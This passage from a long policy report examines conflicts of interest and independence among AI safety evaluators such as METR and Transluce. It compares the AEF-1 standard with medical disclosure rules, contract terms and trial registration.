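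Bak-Coleman described a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that pay for evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, METR board member Rajiv Dattani was a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another group, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR.

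The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applied this test to the whole network and asked how readers would feel if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that assessed oil companies. Bak-Coleman expected people to answer that some investors, such as Moskovitz and Tuna, had moved their shares into charities. Moving the shares removes the personal profit, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the share price rises.

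Neither critic identifies a METR result that these ties changed. Tracing connections also does not show how much influence each one carries. A foundation that supplies half of an evaluator's budget matters more than a former adviser, but both count as a connection. The ties could even have opposing effects. Many of these funders began giving to AI safety because they feared what the companies might build, so they might welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one.

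Shared funders probably have more effect on which questions evaluators ask. METR was founded to study whether humans could lose control of AI, and it would probably study this whoever paid for it. But if the same few donors support most of the evaluators that companies admit, the embedded teams may all look for similar dangers and pay less attention to others, such as chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers. This would be a form of industrial selection, with philanthropists as well as companies doing the selecting.

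### Access without authority

Several of the objections have little to do with money. SE Gyges pointed out that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, while Anthropic can send METR's staff home at any time. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A team that size can study a few questions well, but it can't watch everything the company does.

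Evaluators accept part of this criticism. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, called talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. Cotra explained that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Safety evaluators often have to rely on judgement because they lack the kind of agreed rules that accountants can follow. Cotra concluded that the evidence should be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards.

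In practice the companies decide what becomes public. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator who had just finished a project on loss-of-control risk at several companies wrote that groups like METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. This takes time away from the assessment and puts the burden of proof on the evaluator instead of the company. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported.

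Funding from sources with no stake in AI would address some of these objections, and a legal right of access would address others.

| Objection to METR's role | Would unconnected funding fix it? | Would a legal right of access fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free tokens are worth millions | Yes, if METR could then buy its own | No |
| Funders have ties to Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Staff have friends at the companies | No | No |
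| The team is too small | Partly | No |
| Anthropic can end the access | No | Yes |
| Anthropic can redact the evidence | No | Only if the law also covered publication |

Even if a government had paid for METR's assessment, the same agreement between METR and Anthropic would have let the company remove the same evidence. The redactions limited what the public learned more than any known tie to a funder did. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic prefers, would make Accenture's position less awkward but would leave Anthropic in control of access and redactions.

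Companies could give up some of this control without a new law. SE Gyges argued that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an established auditor enforceable powers of oversight. Such a contract could, for example, guarantee access for a fixed period, so that a critical finding would not put the auditor's remaining access at risk.

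## What disclosure rules require and what they change

A nonprofit that depends on a company's help can still tell readers about it. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the nonprofit keep the money and access, which is probably why it is a common safeguard. Medicine has the most detailed rules, and some AI conferences have adopted similar ones. Hardly any of these rules would apply to a safety report that a group like METR posts on its own website.

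### The medical journals' form

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose journals require every author to fill in a disclosure form with 13 items. The first item covers all support for the work itself, including money, materials, and writing help, with no time limit. The others cover the previous 36 months and include grants, consulting fees, shares, and gifts of equipment or services.

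On the ICMJE disclosure form, authors name each payer but don't have to state amounts. While the committee was drafting the form, one of its editors said people find it hard to agree on which amounts are important, according to MDedge. Reito (2026), in *ICMJE Disclosure Form*, listed personal payments from the University of Helsinki and two other Finnish organisations, but a reader can't tell whether each paid €100 or €10,000.

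Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, articles should also describe the sponsor's role in designing, analysing and writing up the study, and any limits it set on publication. Deliberately failing to disclose a relationship counts as misconduct. ICMJE (2026) added in January that contracts for sponsored research should explicitly give authors access to the data. It also told authors not to list funders that had contributed nothing to the work. Listing them could make a study that depended on one company appear to have many backers.

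### The US Public Health Service rule

The Public Health Service (PHS) includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The PHS conflict-of-interest rule covers any institution, including a nonprofit, that seeks or receives PHS research money, and it also covers everyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research. The government last revised the rule in 2011, when it cut the main disclosure threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, according to Policy & Medicine's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011).

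Researchers must tell their institution about their financial interest in a company listed on the stock market if it totals more than $5,000 and appears related to their job. The total is what the company paid them over the past year plus the value of their shares in it, including their spouse's and dependent children's payments and shares. For an unlisted company, any shareholding counts. A researcher with $2,000 of shares in an unlisted AI company would therefore have to disclose them, but would have to disclose $2,000 of shares in a listed company only if other payments brought the total above $5,000.

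The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), sets out the steps:

1. Researchers disclose their interests by the time of the grant application, then at least once a year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new one.
2. An official at the institution decides whether each interest could "directly and significantly" affect the research. If so, it is a financial conflict of interest.
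3. The institution adopts a plan to manage the conflict before it spends any of the grant. If the interest arises during the project, it has 60 days.
4. The institution reports the conflict to the funder.

An institution that misses a financial conflict of interest or handles it late has 120 days to review the affected research, according to NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest*. The public learns only about senior staff's conflicts that an official at the institution has confirmed. The institution can either post these conflicts online or answer requests about them within five business days, according to NIH's *4.1.10 Financial Conflict of Interest*.

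The rule covers researchers' personal finances, except the salary their own institution pays them. If an AI company gives a nonprofit $3 million and the nonprofit uses it to pay the ten people who test the company's model, the rule does not require any of them to disclose that the company funds their salaries.

### The Sunshine Act

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health care law, makes the payer report instead of the recipient. Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must tell the government what they give to doctors, certain other clinicians and teaching hospitals. In 2026 they must report any payment or gift worth $13.82 or more, and smaller ones once the year's total for a recipient exceeds $138.13, according to *Data Collection* by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare.

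Companies submit each year's figures by the end of the following March. Recipients then have 45 days to check them before CMS publishes them in a searchable database by 30 June. CMS's *Open Payments* puts the total for 2025 at $14.67 billion, in 17.07 million records. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* reports that $9.50 billion of this was for research and $1.25 billion was the value of shares and other stakes that doctors or their families held in the companies. CMS doesn't judge which payments create a conflict of interest or settle disputes over their accuracy.

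AI has no equivalent disclosure rule. If it did, a public database would list the dollar value of Google's credits for Ai2 and of the free model use that Anthropic gives METR, whether or not the recipients mentioned them.

### AI conferences

The rule at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, fits AI research better than the medical rules do. NeurIPS (2026) requires the final version of every accepted paper to include a funding statement and a list of competing interests, each covering 36 months. The funding statement must mention computing hardware and cloud services, which NeurIPS has named in its rule since 2020. Authors must also list financial relationships with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, however small the payment.

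Disclosures don't have to include amounts, though. The conference's sample wording, "GPUs donated by YYY", doesn't include the number of GPUs.

In 2022 FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, went further on companies' roles, announcing that detailed disclosures would become compulsory the next year (FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure*). It told authors to declare any part played in the work by people at their own organisation who were not listed as authors. This would reveal, for example, that a company's lawyers had edited an employee's paper.

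Reviewers at both conferences judge papers without this information because it could identify the authors. In its guide for the 2027 conference, FAccT (2026) tells authors to leave out the competing interests section until after acceptance. ICML (2026), another large AI conference, also defines conflicts of interest, but its definitions concern who may review a paper.

### What the rules miss in nonprofit AI research

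The table shows how three of the rules would apply to a nonprofit that tests AI models. The first column applies if the group publishes in a medical journal, the second if it takes PHS money, and the third if it publishes at NeurIPS. The Sunshine Act would not apply, because the group is neither a clinician nor a teaching hospital.

| Tie to an AI company | ICMJE form | PHS rule | NeurIPS statement |
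|---|---|---|---|
| Computing credits used in the study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free use of the company's models | Yes, as a service | No | Probably |
| Grant towards the group's general budget | Yes, if it paid for an author's time | No | Probably |
| Shares that a researcher owns | Yes | Yes, above the threshold | Probably |
| Shares that the group's donor owns | No | No | No |

The NeurIPS rule doesn't mention free model use, but it covers outside support for "any aspect" of the work, so authors would struggle to justify leaving it out. The last row shows a bigger gap. Authors would have to name a foundation that paid for their study, but they wouldn't have to disclose that the foundation owns shares in the company whose model they tested.

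Groups can avoid the journal and conference rules by publishing on their own websites, as METR and Epoch AI often do. They have good reason to, since a journal might take a year to publish a report on a model that its developer will replace in six months. But readers then see only what the group chooses to disclose, because AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is voluntary.

American tax law makes only some sponsorship public. Charities file an annual return, Form 990, which anyone can read. They must give the tax authorities the names of their larger donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000, but most charities other than private foundations may remove the names from the public copy. Under the official instructions, charities must also leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of the contributions they report. A group that received $1 million of free computing might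 therefore report none of it as income on its public return.

A reader can sometimes find a gift in the funder's filings instead of the recipient's, because foundations list the grants they make. This doesn't work if a company gives money directly, or if an employee gives through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity's return lists the recipient but not the employee.

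### How often authors leave out their ties

*Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009) compared surgeons' disclosures with companies' payment records. Five makers of artificial hips and knees had published their payments for 2007. The researchers looked for 344 of these payments in the disclosures for a large orthopaedics conference the following year and found 71% of them. Surgeons had declared 79% of the payments directly related to their presentations but only about half of the unrelated ones. Those who explained an omission most often said the payment was unrelated to their topic.

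That excuse is weaker when the money comes from the study's sponsor. Wayant and colleagues (2018) used the Sunshine Act database to check disclosures by American cancer specialists who had written up trials of newly approved drugs. They found that 32% had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. Some mismatches may be the companies' reporting errors, since recipients don't have to check their entries.

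Statements about the sponsor's role can also be incomplete. Offord reported on a Danish-led study suggesting that companies may play down their involvement when academics publish the results. Most social media research articles with company ties did not disclose them, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

NeurIPS has a broad disclosure rule, but outsiders have no good way to find out how many authors follow it. AI companies publish no list of payments comparable to the one used to check disclosures in orthopaedic papers.

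### Do readers take disclosures into account?

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 responded. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company as the funder, named NIH or gave no funder.

The doctors noticed the difference in rigour, but they also trusted company-funded trials less. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high (0.52 times) when a company had paid for the trial as when NIH had. If 50 of every 100 doctors would prescribe the drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34 would do so after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

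The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that this would lead doctors to ignore good evidence. The worry is reasonable, but some discount makes sense even for a well-run trial, because sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor even though their methods are no worse. The doctors could not work out from one line about funding how large the discount should be.

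A later experiment with real papers found no such discount. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to see or not see the authors' ICMJE disclosures. Across 3,041 reviews, both groups rated the papers' quality at about 2.7 out of 5 on average. If reviewers for AI conferences behave the same way, showing them the funding statements would change few decisions.

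The results of the two experiments could differ because the doctors had little information beyond a short summary of an unfamiliar drug, while the reviewers had a whole paper to criticise. Readers of AI safety evaluations may be more like the doctors, because they often see a headline score and can't examine the model or the private evidence behind it.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects the person who makes it. Students looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and earned money for guessing the value accurately. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the pairs where the adviser earned more for a high guess, the guesser learned how the adviser was paid.

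Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

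The same three researchers found this result again in 2011, but it has not appeared in every experiment. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a different advice experiment and found, as their title says, that *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose it, more of them turned it down, and their advice became less biased.

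The last experiment is the most relevant to nonprofits that can refuse a sponsor. A group that expects to publish its contracts might not sign one that lets a company delete findings. An evaluator that can get model access only from the company it assesses has less choice, so its position is closer to that of the advisers in the first experiment. But unlike those advisers, who were students advising a stranger about coins, the evaluator has a reputation to protect.

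### Prescribing after payments became public

Studies of how disclosure laws affect real decisions have had mixed results. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that early laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors chose brand-name drugs over cheaper generics.

*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) studied a 2009 Massachusetts disclosure law by comparing doctors in counties along the state border with doctors just across it, who had similar patients but were under a different law. Prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, the three drug classes examined, all fell on the Massachusetts side. The study can't show whether patients were better off, since some of the lost prescriptions may have been useful.

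The same team later examined the national database and estimated that publishing the data reduced companies' monthly payments to doctors by 2% on average. The payments remain common, with $14.67 billion reported for 2025.

Patients probably had little to do with any of these changes. In a national survey by Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues (2017), only 5% of American adults knew whether their own doctor had received company payments. Doctors and companies more likely changed their behaviour because they knew someone could look up the payments. Disclosure could work the same way in AI, where a few journalists and rival researchers read funding pages closely, but only if those pages are detailed enough to reveal anything embarrassing.

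### A model disclosure

Imagine that Alder, a nonprofit, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of the models belongs to Brightwater, a company that also gives Alder free computing in the form of model use. Alder could publish this statement on the first page of its report:

> Brightwater gave Alder free model use worth $600,000 at list prices in 2026. Alder used $100,000 of that for this test and $500,000 for other research. Alder's cash spending for the year was $4 million. Brightwater can end the arrangement with 30 days' notice. Alder made 20 attempts at each task with Brightwater's model, but it had to pay for the rival model and could afford only five attempts per task. Brightwater reviewed a draft for 14 days and requested six changes. Alder corrected two errors, refused three requests and removed one passage because its contract required it. The conclusion about attacks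 on power grids depends partly on that passage. No author owns Brightwater shares, but a foundation that gave 30% of Alder's cash income owns about $50 million worth. Alder tested three Brightwater models in 2026 and has published results for two. Brightwater did not let it publish the third.

The NeurIPS sample wording would reduce the first paragraph to "model use donated by Brightwater". From the longer version, a reader can calculate that replacing the gift at list prices would cost 15% of Alder's cash spending. Losing the gift would mostly affect other research, so Alder has a reason to keep Brightwater happy even if it could easily afford this one test. The 15% figure is probably too high, because Alder would use less if it had to pay.

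The number of attempts affects how to read the scores. Suppose both models have a 10% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt, and Alder counts a task as solved if any attempt works. Brightwater's model would solve it 88% of the time with 20 attempts, and the rival model 41% of the time with five, so Brightwater's would look about twice as dangerous even though the two are equally capable. Free computing can therefore make the sponsor's model look worse, while a reader who knew only that Brightwater had helped would probably expect the bias to favor Brightwater. Alder could fix this by also reporting both models' results from five attempts.

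A reader also learns that one of the three results is missing, and has reason to be more cautious about the conclusion on power grids than about the others. The reader can't tell from the statement what the missing result was, or whether Alder chose gentler wording before Brightwater saw the draft.

Alder could publish all this only if its contract allowed it. Epoch AI's contract kept it from naming OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath, so a group needs to secure the right to disclose before it accepts a company's help.

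## Limits on payment, control and staff conflicts

Universities have negotiated contracts with drug companies for decades, and four terms largely determine who controls a study. Without a right to publish, researchers may have to keep a bad result to themselves. A long review period lets the company delay the paper. Whoever owns the data can decide who analyses it. Finally, a company that can end the study at any time could stop it when early results look poor, leaving no final result to publish.

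### Terms that medical schools accept

In September 2000 the biotechnology company Immune Response filed a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco, whose researchers had published negative results for the company's experimental AIDS vaccine, Remune. The researchers had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analyses into their paper. The company had demanded that they not publish and had withheld some of the data. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed publication. The right to publish helped the university in court but did not get the researchers the missing data.

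Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed the administrators who negotiate clinical trial contracts for American medical schools, and 107 of the 122 institutions they approached took part. More than 85% of the administrators said their office would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise the paper or decide whether to publish it. They agreed much less about some other terms.

| Contract term | Would allow | Would refuse | Unsure |
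|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Sponsor may draft the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor may stop researchers sharing data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

About a quarter of the schools would have accepted the term that the Remune researchers refused. A company that found one school too strict could probably have taken its trial to another. Disputes were common even after both sides had signed. In the previous year, 75% of administrators had dealt with at least one dispute over payment, 30% with one over intellectual property and 17% with one over control of the data or access to it.

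### Stated standards and actual contracts

Administrators may sign different terms from those they say they would accept. An earlier survey by a team at Duke University asked how often contracts met the ICMJE medical editors' standard that authors should have access to all of a trial's data. At the typical school, only 1% of contracts guaranteed this access to authors reporting on trials with several sites, compared with 50% at institutions that coordinated such trials, according to Duke Health. Most contracts gave a school the data on its own patients, but a school that treated 30 of a trial's 600 patients can't tell from those 30 whether the drug worked.

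Several people told the Duke team that they felt powerless in negotiations. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* quotes one of them describing her institution as "just a small medical school". A nonprofit AI evaluator may be in an even weaker position. A school can run trials for a different drug company, but an evaluator that wants to study one company's unreleased model can only get access from that company.

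In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the plans for 647 trials with company involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these plans, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) let the company review papers in advance or block them. The wording was often too vague to tell which, so it is unknown how many companies could have blocked a paper. A study of 88 Danish trial plans, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half.

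The terms depended heavily on who was formally responsible for the trial. Only 3% of the agreements left the researchers free to publish when a company was responsible, compared with 64% when the researchers were responsible but a company supplied drugs or other help. Researchers who run their own trials may also choose companies that ask for less. Still, these agreements show that a company can provide in-kind support without getting a say over publication.

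Readers rarely learned about the restrictions. For 197 of the 268 published trials with a known agreement (74%), the paper did not mention it. Statements in 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding plans contained a restriction.

The restrictions do not seem to have become rarer. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a 2021 comparison of 42 trial plans, found explicit limits on publication in 29 of the 32 trials that companies had fully funded (91%), compared with 92% of company-run trials in the older sample. Only one of the ten partly funded trials in the 2021 comparison had such limits. The sponsor clearly owned the data in 19 of the 32 fully funded trials, and the researchers owned it in none.

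All of these studies count contract terms, and nobody appears to have tested whether schools with stricter policies produce different trial results. The closest evidence is on publication. Kasenda and colleagues found papers for 60% of the company-run trials and 60% of the researcher-run ones, although their contract terms differed greatly. If companies often used their contracts to block papers outright, the rate for company-run trials should probably be lower. But the two kinds of trial differ in other ways, and a publication rate doesn't measure what a company changed in a paper before it appeared.

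### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have begun to write similar rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so it helped set the standard by which readers may judge it. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, according to the Forum's open letter to AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

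Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being tested did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This is narrower than a ban on payment, since a company can pay for one test without controlling the group that runs it.

According to Transluce, Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Two groups could have quite different rules on money and recusal and both comply.

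Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Part 3 of the clause covers shares that the company's competitors hold in the evaluator, and Part 5 covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

Some adopters go further on control. SecureBio, for example, keeps the final say over its methods, analysis and wording. It shows AI developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information for removal. This power is much narrower than the veto Anthropic held over METR's October review.

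### Gaps in the checklist

When Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's ties to industry in November 2026, some people involved in its work pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complained that the standard ran to about 19 pages and 39 references without engaging with the existing research on conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman invented an example of conflicts of interest that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal. An evaluator leaves an AI company and gives his shares in it to his sister. His father's charity funds his evaluation group, and his father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers the evaluator a much better-paid job. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations to test its models.

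The general rule in clause 2.4 would cover much of it, because a job offer from the company being tested is clearly a potential conflict of interest. But the evaluator decides what is relevant and could leave out a tie as unrelated, as some surgeons did with their payments. A direct question about job offers would make such an omission harder to justify.

Bak-Coleman found examples of the employment gap. In one, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR accurately answered "No" to simultaneous employment on its checklist. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but AEF-1 did not require the person to leave the team.

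A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the former job. A co-author of Transluce's report on AI and mental health, which evaluated GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety document for the same model. Medical and scientific journals address such conflicts by asking about ties from previous years. The ICMJE form covers the past 36 months, and the journal *PNAS* covers the past 48. AEF-1 could easily include a similar requirement.

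The gap on competitors is harder to judge. Clause 2.2 bars control only by the company under test, so OpenAI could in principle control a group that evaluates Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart doctors' guideline panels have a stricter rule, under which a member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

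The holdings of relatives and donors are also difficult to disclose because evaluators may not know about them. An evaluator who knows about a spouse's job may not know about a sister's investments. Bak-Coleman also objected that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The medical and conference rules have the same gap as AEF-1. A group could ask its largest donors about their holdings and publish the answers, but this would be harder with a pooled fund that has thousands of contributors.

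Disclosure can't do much about the last problem, future access. Readers would already guess that an evaluator hopes the company will invite it back, and stating this openly wouldn't remove the evaluator's reason to go easy on the company.

### Conditions for embedded evaluators

The open letter of 18 September 2026 tries to deal with access more directly, because it is about what companies should do. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman. The signatories also included leaders of evaluation groups, which would gain work if companies followed the advice. The letter sets out five conditions:

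1. Evaluators should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different kinds of expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
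3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a process with a time limit.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

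Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would probably fail the first condition because it is also a large customer. A flat fee would pass, since the company would owe it regardless of what the evaluator found. But an evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope that a favorable report will lead to another contract, even though no written term makes the next contract depend on one.

The third condition would probably not have prevented Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research, because Anthropic could present its aim of not helping other developers as a matter of intellectual property or public safety. The time limit applies to the redaction process, so it would speed up publication without guaranteeing that the redacted evidence would ever be published.

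In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum names lawsuits and funding as means of retaliation. An evaluator like METR, which takes no company money, has more to lose if the company ends its access. The letter's general wording could cover that, but a company can decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason, so retaliation would be hard to prove.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the company and the evaluator settle access rights before a review begins, so that the company can't restrict them once the evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that a company with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) goes further and recommends written terms that last for several years and cover renewal. It applies this standard to Kenya's part in an international exercise to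 test AI agents, and finds that the public record did not show how long Kenya's access would last or how it could be renewed.

Longer contracts should reduce the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish a harsh report in the first year and still have two years of work left. The pressure would return as renewal approached, but less often than under single-test contracts.

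### METR's and Transluce's rules on money

METR and Transluce have both adopted AEF-1, but they disagree about whose money an evaluator can safely take.

| Kind of support | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Has accepted none | May accept it, including for evaluations |
| Donations from AI companies' employees | Refuses them from frontier companies | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
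| Free computing or model use | Accepts it | May accept it, and discloses it in the research that used it |

Refusing employees' donations could cost METR a lot of money. If Transluce adopted the same rule, it would have to replace more than a third of its income. The cost may grow as more employees become able to sell their shares and donate the money. METR also has to rely more on foundations, some of which have their own ties to AI wealth.

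METR's rule oddly bars an Anthropic engineer from giving it $100, even though Anthropic's managers would have no say in the gift. Yet METR accepts large amounts of free model use, which those managers could withdraw. METR can reasonably defend accepting free use to test unreleased models, because only the developer can supply them. Free use is harder to defend for general research and engineering, where METR could pay for at least some of it if it had the money.

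Transluce can raise money from more people, but it has to persuade readers to trust a group that receives so much money from the staff of companies it evaluates. Its policy rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or forbid a line of research. It also requires a developer that pays for an evaluation to disclose the payment, including when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator. Some companies may prefer an evaluator with fewer requirements.

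Transluce does not hold shares in AI developers or anything else directly tied to their value, so its savings do not grow when a company it evaluates does well. But it gives up the gains that Epoch AI hopes to make from AI stocks, and a donor who wants to give it Anthropic shares would probably have to sell them first.

Recusal could also deprive a small group of the person who knows most about a system, because experts on a company's models have often worked there and may still own its shares. Transluce removes anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluations of that developer's systems. The rule covers employees, board members and some contractors, and it includes interests held through a spouse, partner or dependent. Unlike the US Public Health Service rule, the policy does not set an amount for "significant". It also does not automatically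 exclude former employees who have sold their shares, although staff must report potential conflicts and Transluce can recuse them or check their work more closely.

By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work" and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. There is a good case for payment, because when a charity tests a company's product for free, its donors cover a cost that the company could easily afford. But financial auditing, the best-known of those industries, has legal duties and agreed rules that AI evaluation still lacks.

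### How Europe may score independence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the large-scale risks these models create, and developers are expected to use outside evaluators as part of that assessment. The European Commission's AI Office, which checks whether developers comply, wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

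The Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as evaluators free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants generally welcomed the proposal, but they raised concerns and suggested changing the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office cautions that its views may change as the field develops.

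"Operational" influence could matter most for embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic. A pass-or-fail rule might exclude them for using the company's offices and equipment. A scoring system could instead lower METR's rating without disqualifying it, depending on how much weight the Office gave each kind of influence.

A score from the Office would also have more force than AEF-1, which evaluators apply to themselves, because the Office could consider the score when judging whether a developer had complied with the law. But the Office would have its own conflict of interest in METR's case, because it pays METR for technical advice on loss-of-control risks.

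## Registration, pooled funds and other barriers between sponsor and result

Contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies leave a sponsor and its researchers dealing directly with each other. Another approach is to put something between them, such as a public record of what the researchers planned to measure, a fund run by a third party, or an observer. Each has been tried outside AI, and the failures are as useful as the successes for designing an AI version.

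### Declaring outcomes in advance

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes. If a trial of a drug with no effect measures ten unrelated outcomes, tests with the usual 5% error rate will find at least one "significant" difference about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can present that difference as their main result. Registration is meant to prevent this by making them name the main outcome in a public database before they know the results.

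Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, compared trial results before and after registration became routine at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder. They examined 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 times.

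The later trials' other results suggest that registration contributed to the drop in reported successes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as their main outcomes, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Companies contributed money or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so company support did not guarantee a favourable result. But the public institute was directly involved in running nearly 80% of those trials, and Kaplan and Irvin warn that their findings may not apply to trials that companies run themselves.

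A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Every later trial was registered, so there is no unregistered group from the same period to compare them with. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had taken closer control of its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They do not claim that registration caused the decline.

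Timing is another weakness, because the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Those trials must have registered partway through. Registration could still have stopped researchers from changing the outcome measure late in a trial, but it could not have influenced the trial's original design.

Registration also fails if nobody compares the finished paper with the register. A team led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that the papers for 58 of them omitted declared outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish either, as Oostrom's missing antidepressant trials show.

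### Registering a safety evaluation

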